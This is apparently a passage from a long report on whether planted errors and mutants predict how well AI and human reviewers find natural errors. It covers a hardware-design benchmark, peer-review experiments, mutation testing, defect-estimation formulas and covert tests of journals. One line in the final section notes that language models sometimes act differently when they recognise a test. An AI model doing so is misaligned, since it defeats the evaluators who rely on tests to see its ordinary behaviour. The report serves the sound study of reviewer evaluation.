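Planted errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, depending on how the tester makes them. Small mechanical edits, called mutants, are usually easier. In the closest comparison, AI reviewers missed about three times as many real bugs as mutants in the same hardware designs. Skill at finding planted errors partly carries over to natural ones. A planted-error test can identify very weak reviewers, but it ranks good reviewers unreliably, and the share of planted errors a reviewer finds may be far from the share of natural errors they find.

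### Two kinds of bug in the same design

Most comparisons of planted and natural errors use different works for each, so a gap in scores may come from the works instead of the errors. *RTLReviewBench* avoids this by including both kinds of error for the same 42 hardware designs, written in Verilog, a language for describing chips. For each design, the benchmark has a specification, a correct version, a version with a real bug, and a mutant made by one mechanical edit to the correct version. In simulation, the correct version passed its tests and the other two failed.

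Twelve language models read the specification and one version of the code at a time and judged, without running the code, whether it was correct. The specification and the correct version are the same in both comparisons, so only the bug differs.

| | Real bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed, all twelve models | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Bugs missed without Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
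| Correct versions rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants. Yasir Mahmud, who built the benchmark, suggests this is because a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. This is plausible, but he didn't test it.

The correct versions were identical in the two comparisons, so the small difference in how often models rejected them is probably variation between runs. Some of the gap in missed bugs could also come from this variation, though that gap is larger.

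The sample is also effectively smaller than 504, since it consists of 42 bugs judged twelve times each. One very deceptive bug that fooled eight models would account for eight of the 28 misses. No individual model's change in overall accuracy was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The miss rate also depends on the type of mutant. Across the benchmark's full set of 50 mutants, the models missed 5% of those that swapped the two outcomes of an either-or choice, and none of those that swapped a logical operator, such as "and" for "or". A tester who used only the first type would have measured a miss rate close to that for real bugs.

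The "real" bugs in the 42 designs are mistakes that Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models, made when asked to write the designs. They are natural errors, but they may not resemble those an engineer would make.

### Real bugs that weren't bugs

The real bugs needed as much checking as planted errors do. Mahmud started with 120 designs and found that in six of them the logic of the "buggy" version was correct. Three contained an explicit time delay, so the right answer reached the simulated test too late. The other three differed from the correct version only in what the simulator did at the start, before the circuit had settled.

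These six designs produced 59 of the 118 misses in the original benchmark, but in those cases the models had correctly accepted sound code. Removing the six cut the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. It also removed a false finding that reviewers had a blind spot for bugs from one source, a model that researchers had trained further on hardware code. Most reviewers had appeared to miss 30% to 50% of its bugs, but all of those apparent misses came from the three designs with delays.

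Leaving the six designs in would have made real bugs look even harder to find than mutants, so the audit narrowed that gap. It also strengthened the benchmark's main result, that models reject sound code much more often than they miss bugs. The audit halved the misses but barely changed the false rejections, so the number of false rejections per missed bug rose from about 2.8 to 5.5. The audit may not have caught everything. Mahmud inspected the versions whose simulated output differed only slightly from the correct one, and did so after running the models. A mathematical proof that each pair of versions differs would be more thorough.

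### Human readers and natural errors

The evidence on people is harder to interpret because the experiments with natural errors used different readers and papers from the experiments with planted errors.

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues told 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure for discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that can't both be true. The report had 39. In one, the share of a group of 200 patients with a certain condition was listed as 18.1%, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. In another, a measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3.

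The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies. Most readers (62%) found none, and 82% missed the easiest one. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient had a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

This is far below the quarter to a third of major errors that journal referees found in altered manuscripts, but it doesn't show that natural errors are harder to find. Half of the readers were medical students, and the median reading time was 20 minutes. Only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the main tables, while many of the others had been thinking about what the results meant. Even so, readers who had published research and took at least the median time found only 11.5%. Discrepancies like these are the easiest kind of error to plant, as with the 8 mmHg in the altered drug manuscript. A tester could copy Cole's discrepancies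 into a clean report and see whether people find them any more easily.

Referees' ordinary reports provide a different sort of evidence, because nobody was testing the referees when they wrote them. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, collected the first-round reports on 119 manuscripts about randomised trials. Pairs of experts in reviewing medical evidence checked each manuscript against the most important parts of CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report must include. They also checked whether the manuscript's primary outcome, the main measure of success, differed from the one the researchers had registered for the trial.

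Chauvin's team compared the usual referees with 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each junior researcher took an online course and then checked one manuscript using software that listed every item in turn. The table shows how often each group raised a concern. For the usual referees, a concern was counted if it appeared in at least one of a manuscript's reports.

| | Inadequately reported items | Adequately reported items | Switched outcomes | Unswitched outcomes |
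|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual referees | 20% | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| Juniors with the software | 86% | 39% | 61% | 23% |

The referees complained about adequately reported items at least as often as about inadequately reported ones, so a complaint about blinding, for example, did not indicate whether the manuscript described blinding properly. Some complaints about adequate items may have been reasonable, since a referee can want more detail than the experts required. But a test that planted omissions and measured only recall would have found 20% recall and missed the more worrying result, that complaints did not distinguish adequate from inadequate reporting.

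The juniors were better at telling the two kinds of item apart, but their advantage on switched outcomes was smaller than it looks. They score about 1.0 on switched outcomes and the usual referees about 0.8 on d′, the measure from airport screening that separates skill from readiness to complain. The software also followed the same list that the experts used for the answer key, and the juniors only had to check items, while the referees had to judge the whole study and weren't asked to tick off items.

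*Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last submitted versions of 93 trial reports. Of these, 35 never explained how the researchers generated the random assignment of patients, and 11 added the explanation during review. If these 46 are all the reports that began without it, review fixed 24% of them. The same calculation gives 22% for the sample size, 19% for blinding, and 15% for how the researchers kept the next patient's assignment secret.

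These are shares of gaps repaired, so they leave out any gap that a referee pointed out but the authors ignored. Hopewell and colleagues found 16 manuscripts in which a referee's comment led to no change. Review also did some harm. In 15 manuscripts, the authors added analyses that a referee had asked for but that weren't in the trial's plan. Planted-error tests don't measure this kind of harm.

The repair rates and Chauvin's 20% are a little lower than most of the figures for planted major errors, even though they describe all of a manuscript's referees together. This suggests that natural flaws are harder to find, but the flaws in these two studies are missing details, while the planted errors included wrong conclusions and biased randomisation, which a referee has more reason to mention.

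### Near misses and wrong starts

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, gave the same students both natural and planted bugs. In a beginners' programming course at the University of Auckland, 917 students described what a program should do, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the program failed hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the same model inserted a bug, and software checked that the altered program ran but failed a test. Students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, but the screen didn't show whether a bug was natural or planted.

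When the first program contained an injected bug, the student's next step solved the problem 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the bug was natural. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters after an injected bug and 24 after a natural one.

This does not measure detection, because students already knew from the failed tests that something was wrong. Pădurean and colleagues also warn against reading the gap as a difference in difficulty. Bugs could be injected only into correct programs, which were more likely when the task was easy and the student had described it well. On the hardest task, adding binary numbers, 93% of first programs had natural bugs and only 4% had injected ones.

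The scoring also widened the gap for students who asked the model to try again. Their attempt counted as a success if the new program would have passed before the software planted another bug in it. Students with an injected bug had already written a request that produced a correct program, so asking again was likely to succeed.

Planted errors can generally be fixed with one change, because testers make them by altering correct work. A natural error may come from misunderstanding the whole task, and then no small repair exists. The self-trained repair model described earlier fixed far more of the small errors that annotators had planted than of other models' natural errors.

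Work with a planted error is usually close to correct, which could make the error easier or harder to find. A planted error often clashes with something the tester left alone, while a program written from a misunderstanding may be consistent throughout, so that a reviewer can catch the error only by comparing the program with the specification. But work that is wrong from the start may be wrong in many places, any of which could raise suspicion.

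### AI reviewers of published papers

For scientific papers, the usual compromise is to measure precision on natural errors and recall on planted ones. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that don't match. One copy of the model lists possible mistakes, and another removes those it classifies as false. They ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of the papers.

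To measure precision, the researchers checked all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million items when it was about 0.3 million. In another, the researchers constructed a counterexample to a theorem that its authors had claimed to prove. These natural errors had passed peer review, so the checker evidently finds some that referees miss or don't bother to report.

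The people who confirmed the mistakes had built the checker and could read its reasoning, which may have made them more lenient. The checker had also flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each of the 60 papers, so the 83% may not hold for papers in general. Many of the false alarms came from software that misread the page, for example by dropping a square root, or from authors who used an unusual letter for a familiar quantity.

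The researchers couldn't measure the checker's recall on the same papers, because nobody knew all the mistakes in them. They therefore planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It found 67% of the errors in mathematics, 62% in tables and figures, 56% in the text and 54% in cross-references.

Weighting these figures by how often the checker reported each kind of mistake in real papers raises the average only to about 62%, so the mix of types hardly matters here. But the weights come from mistakes the checker found, so a kind it never notices would get no weight. Matching the mix also doesn't make the planted mistakes as hard to find as natural ones. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately planted some easy mistakes, such as miscalculations, and others that required specialist knowledge.

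SPOT, a benchmark that Guijin Son and colleagues published in 2025, measures recall on natural errors. It contains 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, drawn from 83 published papers. The best model found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of those it reported were among the 91.

The precision figures of 6% and 83% differ mostly because the two studies counted differently. Bianchi's team had people check each complaint, whereas SPOT counts a complaint as correct only if it matches a listed error. A paper with one acknowledged error can have five others that nobody has reported, and a reviewer who found only those five would score zero. SPOT also tested models from early 2025, which were weaker than those in the planted-error tests of 2026, so its 21% can't be compared directly with their 71% to 81%.

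LimitGen, another benchmark from 2025, contains both planted and natural flaws. Its researchers planted some by altering good papers and took the others from limitations that human reviewers had noted. The natural set includes only flaws that reviewers thought worth mentioning. An AI reviewer therefore scores well on it by raising the same concerns they did, and gets no credit for finding a flaw they all overlooked.

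### Natural errors that somebody has caught

Natural test sets are biased too, because they include only errors that somebody has already found. Their answer keys may also be incomplete. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies in the heart trial after long study, and their readers found two more.

*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, a study by a group at Imperial College London, shows how much an answer key can depend on who writes it. Three scientists each read 100 trial reports, and a senior scientist checked the results. They agreed on 479 discrepancies, of which 62% had been noticed by only one of the three scientists and 14% by all three. The average scientist found about 46%, so a key written by one of them would, on average, have left out more than half of the list.

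*Mistakes found in paper that identified retraction-error link* (Times Higher Education, 2015) reports that an academic found three mistakes in a paper linking retractions to errors almost as soon as it appeared, and wondered whether the researchers had planted them to test readers. In fact, the researchers had not proofread well enough.

Reviewers catch the easy errors first, so the errors that go unnoticed tend to be the hard ones. Suppose a set of papers has 50 easy errors, each of which a reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, each found 10% of the time. The reviewer's recall on all 100 errors is 45%. An earlier reviewer with the same abilities would have found, on average, 40 of the easy errors and 5 of the hard ones. A test made from those 45 errors is mostly easy, and the later reviewer would score about 72% on it.

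In general, let *p* be the chance of finding a given error, which varies from one error to the next. If the finder and the tested reviewer have the same chances and work independently, the expected score on the errors already found is

mean of *p* + (variance of *p* ÷ mean of *p*).

The more the errors differ in difficulty, the more the test overstates the reviewer's skill. In the example, the mean is 0.45 and the variance is 0.1225, which gives 0.72.

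The errors left in published work have been filtered the opposite way, because referees have already caught some of the easy ones. The table continues the example with the same reviewer.

| Errors in the test | Easy | Hard | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| Those an earlier reviewer found | 40 | 5 | 72% |
| Those a referee missed | 10 | 45 | 23% |
| Those a referee missed but a later reader found | 8 | 4.5 | 55% |

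The same reviewer scores from 23% to 72% on natural errors, depending on how the errors reached the tester. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT experiment resemble those in the second row, because a human rater had already caught each one. The errors in SPOT belong in the last row, because they passed peer review and somebody noticed them afterwards. The software agent from an earlier section fits this pattern, because it found a larger share of the bugs that people caught before accepting a change than of those caught later.

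The manuscripts that Hopewell's and Chauvin's teams studied are a less extreme version of the third row. Both teams started from published articles and worked back to the submitted drafts. A manuscript that was rejected after referees spotted a flaw entered the sample only if one of the journals in the study published it later. This makes the referees look worse than they were.

The size of the bias depends on whether the finder and the tested reviewer struggle with the same errors. An AI critic might easily check a long calculation that a human reader would skip, so a set of errors that people caught would understate its ability. The set would be unbiased if the finder's and the reviewer's chances of catching each error were unrelated, but they probably are related, since different AI reviewers miss many of the same errors.

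The hardware benchmark largely avoids this problem because simulation found its bugs, so no reader had to notice them. But simulation would miss a bug that shows up only for inputs nobody simulated, and the faulty design would be labelled as correct.

### Mutants and real faults in software testing

Long before AI critics existed, software engineers studied whether planted errors can replace natural ones. They wanted to score test suites, which are collections of automatic checks that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. A suite's mutation score is the share of mutants, or copies of the program with planted errors, that fail at least one of its checks. Mutants are easy to make and real faults are scarce, so the engineers asked whether a suite with a high mutation score also catches real faults.

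Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) ran many test suites on a group of programs with known faults and compared the detection rates. Mutants, which are faults generated automatically, were detected at rates similar to those of real faults. Faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones, whereas in the hardware benchmark the planted faults were easier. People who plant faults for an experiment have reason to leave out the obvious ones, as many of the AI testers did when they discarded errors that a model could find.

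Just and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults that developers had repaired in five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also detected more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the program each suite ran, since running more code catches more faults of every kind. For 73% of the real faults, suites that detected the fault were also more likely to detect certain ordinary mutants. The researchers found no such mutants for the other faults, so a mutation score doesn't measure how well a suite detects them.

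Papadakis and colleagues (2018) examined another explanation for the correlation, the size of the suite. A suite with 500 checks will usually detect more mutants and more real faults than one with 50, even if each check is no better. Among suites of equal size, mutation score correlated only weakly with real fault detection. The suites with the highest mutation scores still caught clearly more real faults than the others, so mutants were useful as a target for improving a suite, but much less useful for predicting how many real faults an average suite would catch.

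The length of an AI reviewer's report has a similar effect. Systems that write more comments find more planted errors, and presumably more natural ones too. If one reviewer writes 50 comments per paper and another writes 12, the first could score higher on both kinds of error just because it writes more, making the two scores appear to agree. A fair check of whether skill carries over would limit all reviewers to the same number of comments.

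Test suites also differ from reviewers because a test has to make the program run the faulty line and produce a wrong output, whereas a reviewer has to notice the line while reading. A swapped operator in a rarely used part of a program may escape every test and still be obvious to someone reading the code. Results on test suites are therefore only indirect evidence of how well people and AI critics find faults by reading.

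### Ranking reviewers and measuring their recall

A planted-error test can misestimate recall on natural errors and still rank reviewers correctly. The ranking is enough for an editor choosing between two AI reviewers, but estimating how many errors will get into print requires an accurate recall figure.

The hardware benchmark allows a small check of both questions. The twelve models rank almost the same by accuracy on the 42 designs with real bugs as on the same designs with mutants, with a rank correlation of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. But accuracy also counts the models' judgments of the correct versions, which were the same in both tests and produced most of the mistakes. The correlation therefore mainly shows that models that wrongly reject correct code in one test also do so in the other.

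When the models are ranked only by the bugs they missed, their rankings on real bugs and on mutants have a correlation of about 0.2. Llama 3.3 70B was worst on both, missing 9 real bugs and 4 mutants. No other model missed more than three real bugs or one mutant. Six models missed no mutants but missed one to three real bugs each, while Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no real bugs. The mutants were hard enough to reveal the one poor reviewer but too easy to distinguish the rest. With so few misses, chance alone could have changed the order, and a test with several hundred designs might show more agreement.

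Evidence from other fields suggests a moderate connection between skill at finding planted errors and skill at finding natural ones. Airport screeners who scored higher on projected images also did better in covert tests. In the comparison of five code-reviewing models on planted bugs and real pull requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 came first on both.

Planted errors are least reliable for ranking reviewers when one reviewer has trained on them and the other has not. CriticGPT, which was trained on planted bugs, had a larger advantage over ordinary ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, so a test with planted bugs alone would have overstated how much the training helped.

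Ranking reviewers by recall is unsafe with natural errors too, because a reviewer that rejects most of what it reads will catch most bugs of any kind. In the full hardware benchmark, GPT-4.1 missed two of the 114 buggy designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 59% of the correct designs, against 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Such a reviewer may also be right for the wrong reason. Two language models, with a third to settle disagreements, checked whether each correct "buggy" verdict on the 114 designs named the actual defect, and a person reviewed the verdicts that the models judged to rest on false claims. Overall, 94% of the correct verdicts named the defect. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but identified the defect in only 41%. Tests that ask for a verdict on the whole work give credit even when the reviewer has the wrong defect in mind, unlike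 tests that require the reviewer to locate the planted error.

The absolute rate carries over worst. Multiplying the share of mutants missed by three, as the hardware results suggest, would not reliably correct it, because the right factor varies between reviewers even within that benchmark. Llama missed about twice as many real bugs as mutants, while o4-mini missed three real bugs and no mutants, so no factor could correct its score. The factor would also change with how the errors were planted, as the swapped either-or choices showed, and with how the natural errors were found.

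## Can planted errors tell us how many real errors remain?

Since the 1970s, software engineers have tried to estimate how many errors remain in a program or document after a review. One method uses planted errors, and another compares the reports of two reviewers. The estimates can help a manager decide whether to order a second review, but they tend to be too low because the errors reviewers miss are mostly the hard ones.

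### The seeding estimate

Suppose a tester plants *S* errors in a work that has an unknown number *N* of natural errors. A reviewer then finds *s* of the planted errors and *n* of the natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewer should find about the same share of each:

*n* / *N* ≈ *s* / *S*, so *N* ≈ *nS* / *s*.

The referee of the altered drug manuscript found 7 of the 10 planted errors and made five other complaints. If an expert confirms that three of the five are natural errors, the manuscript had an estimated 3 × 10 / 7, or about 4.3, natural errors, of which the referee missed about one. Counting all five complaints would raise the estimate to 7.1, with about two missed, so false complaints make a manuscript look worse than it is. With only 10 planted errors, the interval for the referee's true recall is wide, and the number of natural errors could be anywhere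 from about three to nine.

H. D. Mills proposed this method in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, uses an example to show how much chance affects the estimate. A program has 80 natural errors, and the tester adds 20. If a programmer finds 25 errors, five of them planted, the estimate is exactly 80. With six planted errors among the 25, the estimate falls to 63, and with four it rises to 105.

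### Two reviewers and no planted errors

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two reviewers. The errors that reviewer A finds correspond to the marked fish, and reviewer B's report corresponds to the second catch. The method needs no planted errors, which avoids the problem of making them realistic.

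Suppose A finds 20 errors, B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's errors. If B also found half of the errors that A missed, then B's 15 errors are half of the total, which must be 30. Together, the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 10 | 10 |
| Missed by A | 5 | about 5 |

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the estimate from a table like this one. If the reviewers' successes are independent, the number in the last cell is the product of the two cells where only one reviewer succeeded, divided by the number found by both, or 10 × 5 / 10. The estimated total is then

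(errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both.

This estimate still works if A is much better than B at finding errors. But the errors A finds must be no easier for B to find than the ones A misses, which is doubtful if some errors are harder to find than others.

The formula is also unstable when the lists share few errors, and it gives no estimate when they share none. Chapman's correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. The corrected estimate in the example is 29.5, and the correction still produces an estimate when the lists share no errors.

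### Tests on software inspections

Briand's team tested these estimates on data from inspections by software professionals at NASA. The experimenters had used eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. They had put back natural errors that the writers had made or that developers had discovered later. Six to eight people had inspected each version, so the researchers could form many smaller groups from the same reports and compare the estimates with the true totals.

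The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, no formula was good enough. Some typically missed the true total by more than 20%, and others occasionally produced wildly wrong estimates, including one that was 15 times the true number.

Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the number of different defects the team found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one person found, where *k* is the number of inspectors. If many defects were found by only one person, there are probably many that nobody found. With three inspectors, the typical jackknife estimate was still 27% too low, so a document with 29 defects would seem to have about 21. The estimates were better with four or more inspectors, which is a large team for many companies.

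One remedy is to correct an estimate using past inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and they reduced the underestimate with a correction based on experience. Briand and colleagues tried adjusting for the size of the errors in earlier estimates, but found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed.

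*Evaluation of capture recapture models* covers two inspections of requirements documents that students wrote for a real project. The estimates were too low after the first inspection and too high after the second, but they still helped show whether a document needed another inspection. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was too little experience of using such estimates in practice.

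A company could also ask the inspectors what share of the defects they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which these estimates had a median error of zero, though the professionals Basili and Selby studied overestimated how much they had found.

An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a document with 30 defects, of which the inspectors find 20, or 67%. Suppose the company wants inspections to find at least 57%, about the average in published studies. If the company underestimates the total by 20%, at 24, the inspectors seem to have found 83%. The company accepts the document, as it would have with the true total.

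El-Emam and Laitenberger then simulated inspections by two people, running 1,000 for each of 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector ability. Chapman's formula led to the best decisions overall about whether to inspect a document again, and did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard that they cite, more than half of respondents had never repeated an inspection.

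### When planted errors are easier to find

The seeding estimate is too low if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and colleagues argued in 1984 that planted errors are much easier to find.

The hardware study from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Its twelve models together caught 495 of 504 mutants and 476 of 504 real bugs. The following estimate is arithmetic on those figures and does not appear in *RTLReviewBench*. A tester who knew only that the models had caught 476 real bugs would estimate the total as

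476 × 504 / 495 ≈ 485,

and conclude that they had missed about 9. They had missed 28.

The true total is 504, so the estimated total is less than 4% too low, but the estimated number of missed bugs is too low by a factor of three. The number of errors remaining is the total minus the number found, so when reviewers catch nearly everything, even a slight mistake in the total can be large compared with what remains. For the same reason, Briand's 27% understates the problem for a manager who wants to know how many defects are left.

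The estimates for single models are no better. Six of the twelve models caught every mutant, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missed real bugs for each, but between them they had missed 11.

Seeding can also overestimate the number of real errors. The hand-planted faults in Andrews, Briand and Labiche's study were harder to detect than real ones, so an estimate based on them would have been too high.

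### When reviewers miss the same errors

Unequal difficulty also distorts the two-reviewer estimate. In one of the combinations that El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated, each of two equally good inspectors has an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard defects and a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy ones. Together they find about 12 of the 30 defects on average, or 41%. But they mostly find the same easy ones, so their lists overlap a lot. Putting the average counts into the formula gives a total of about 15. The inspectors would seem to have found 84% of the defects, and the company would accept a document with about 18 left.

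AI critics have the same problem if they share blind spots. The table gives calculated examples of how correlations like those Zubeldia and colleagues measured between AI reviewers would affect the estimate. The examples assume that a set of papers has 100 errors and that each of two reviewers finds 60.

| Correlation | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
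|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 79 | 88 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 72 | 75 | 3 | 28 |

As the correlation rises, the reviewers together miss more errors, but the formula gives a lower estimate of how many they miss. An editor might be reassured when two AI reviewers largely agree, even if they agree because they have the same weaknesses.

Running one model twice is the extreme case, since Litvak's reruns found no additional errors. If a second run finds only errors that the first one found, the formula gives the first run's count as the total. For GPT-5.5, it would give zero for the number of Litvak's planted errors remaining, but there were 29. Three of the hardware reviewers were similarly consistent. They judged each design five times, with some randomness in their answers, and gave the same verdict all five times for 93% to 94% of the items.

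Reviewers who look for different things have the opposite effect. Their lists share few errors, so the estimate is too high. Porter and Votta's scenarios would probably raise the estimate in this way, because each member of a team searches for a different class of defect. According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, the estimate likewise rises when programmers use different techniques and falls when some errors are hard for everyone to find. Both can happen in the same review, and the overlap alone can't show which effect is larger.

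A tester can give two AI critics work with 100 planted errors and check whether the overlap between the errors they catch implies a total near 100. If it implies 75, their estimate for real errors is probably too low as well. But the size of the correction would depend on whether the critics share blind spots on real errors to the same extent as on planted ones.

### Weighting each kind of error

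To estimate how common each kind of error is in real papers, Litvak suggests running the best AI reviewer, or all of them together, on such papers and sorting the errors they report by kind. He would then multiply the count for each kind by the inverse of its detection rate. If the reviewers catch only 10% of some kind of error, he would assume that there are ten times as many as they reported. (Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false-negative rate, but that would be only about 1.1 in his example.)

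Applying the seeding estimate separately to each kind of error removes the bias that arises because some kinds are harder to find. Suppose AI reviewers catch 90% of planted wrong numbers and 10% of planted omissions, then report 90 wrong numbers and 10 omissions in a set of real papers. The estimate is 100 errors of each kind, even though omissions are only a tenth of those reported. This implies that the reviewers found only half of the errors in those papers.

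The method still assumes that planted and natural errors of the same kind are equally hard to find. It also multiplies false alarms, so someone would have to check the reports before calculating the estimate. If 5 of the 10 reported omissions were mistaken, they would add 50 errors that don't exist, and removing them would lower the weighted estimate to 50.

Estimating the detection rates would also require many more planted errors. Litvak's test has fewer than two per kind. Even ten per kind would be too few for the kinds that are hard to find, since finding one of ten gives a multiplier of 10 and finding two gives 5.

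Planting more errors wouldn't help us estimate how many real errors remain of a kind that no reviewer detects. The measured detection rate is zero, so the multiplier is infinite, but there are no reports to multiply. If reviewers found none of 20 planted errors of that kind, their true recall is probably below about 14%, so the multiplier should be at least 7. But they would report no real errors of that kind whether the papers had none or a thousand, so the estimate would be zero either way. Litvak recognises this, and says that the approach probably won't work yet. For the same reason, the seven omissions that every system missed in his test don't show how often authors leave out the same kind of information.

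## Do reviewers behave the same when they may be tested?

Only one planted-error experiment has compared referees who knew about the study with referees who did not. It found no clear difference, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Developers did find more vulnerabilities on a second look after learning that some code contained one, and language models sometimes act differently when they recognise a test. A tester who wants to see ordinary behaviour has reason not to announce the test, but a covert test deceives people and uses their working time without their agreement.

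### What the referees knew

People may change how they work when they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Referees might search harder than usual, or put in less effort because no real author is waiting for the report.

Schroter and colleagues raised both possibilities about the *BMJ* training trial, whose referees were unpaid and knew that all three papers belonged to a study. Some referees looked up related literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. Of these, some assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted them and looked harder for errors. The team thought such effects were too small to invalidate its conclusions.

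The direct comparison comes from the 1998 experiment at the same journal, in which Godlee and her colleagues treated two of their five groups alike, except that only one knew about the study. They reported a single combined average for the two groups, 1.9 of the eight weaknesses, and no significant differences between any of the groups.

Only 60 referees were unwarned. They returned 37 reports (the total of 221 minus those from referees who knew about the study), a response rate of 62%, compared with 51% for those who knew. The gap could be chance, though a referee may well see less point in reviewing a manuscript that is only a test. With 37 reports, the study could also have missed a difference of half a weakness per referee.

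The orthopaedic journals chose something in between. They warned referees that a test might come, but not when.

| Experiment | What the referees knew |
|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1998, four groups | They were taking part in a study |
| *BMJ*, 1998, fifth group | Nothing |
| *BMJ* training trial | These three papers were part of a study |
| Orthopaedic journals, positive or no-difference result | A test manuscript might arrive within a year |
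| Orthopaedic journal, famous or hidden authors | A study of peer review would take place in the coming year |

### Published papers under invented names

The best-known covert test of journals used published articles instead of planted errors. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 articles from 12 respected psychology journals and replaced the authors and their universities with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The journal's original acceptance served as the known answer.

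The economist Chris Blattman quotes the results on his blog. Only three of the 38 editors and referees recognised a resubmission, so nine papers went through review, and the journals rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

This result fits inconsistent refereeing about as well as it fits bias towards prestigious universities, though many readers took it as proof of bias. These journals rejected about 80% of what they received, so a lottery would have rejected at least eight of the nine papers with a probability of 44%. Peters and Ceci also had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the famous names.

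Critics complained that the psychologists Peters and Ceci had deceived editors and referees who never agreed to take part. The journal printed many commentaries alongside the article, including one by the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss called *Deception in the Study of the Peer-Review Process*. The defence was that Peters and Ceci wanted to see review in its natural setting, and editors who knew of the plan would have been looking for resubmissions. Ernst (1992), in a letter about his own test for reviewer bias, noted that a similar trial aimed at a journal's policy had recently been "deemed unethical".

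*Stress testing journals* repeated the basic idea in May 2018 by submitting an already published paper to a large set of journals. The lead investigator used his real name and contact details, but the team told the journals that the paper was unpublished, which the team openly described as deception.

### A fake cancer drug

For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, which *Science* published in 2013, the journalist John Bohannon wrote a paper with deliberate errors. It claimed that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. Its graph showed that the effect did not depend on the dose, contrary to the text, and the experiment lacked proper controls. He sent versions of the paper under invented African names to 304 open-access journals, which typically charge authors a fee for publication.

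By the time he wrote the article, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. About 60% of these decisions showed no sign of review. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised a scientific problem, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway.

Critics complained most about the choice of journals. Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so he could not show that open access was to blame. Michael Eisen, a biologist who co-founded the open-access publisher PLOS, argued that subscription journals had the same weakness. Bohannon also drew many of his targets from a librarian's list of suspected "predatory" publishers, which collect fees without reviewing papers. On that list, 82% of the publishers that reached a decision accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those from a directory meant to include only reputable journals. The overall acceptance rate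 therefore depends on how many targets he took from each list.

The case for deceiving the journals is stronger here than in most referee experiments. A journal that charges for peer review has promised its authors that review, and a publisher that skips it would be unlikely to do so after a warning. Bohannon also limited the harm by withdrawing the paper whenever a journal accepted it, writing that he had found a serious flaw. Honest editors and referees still lost the time they spent on it.

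### Flawed patches for Linux

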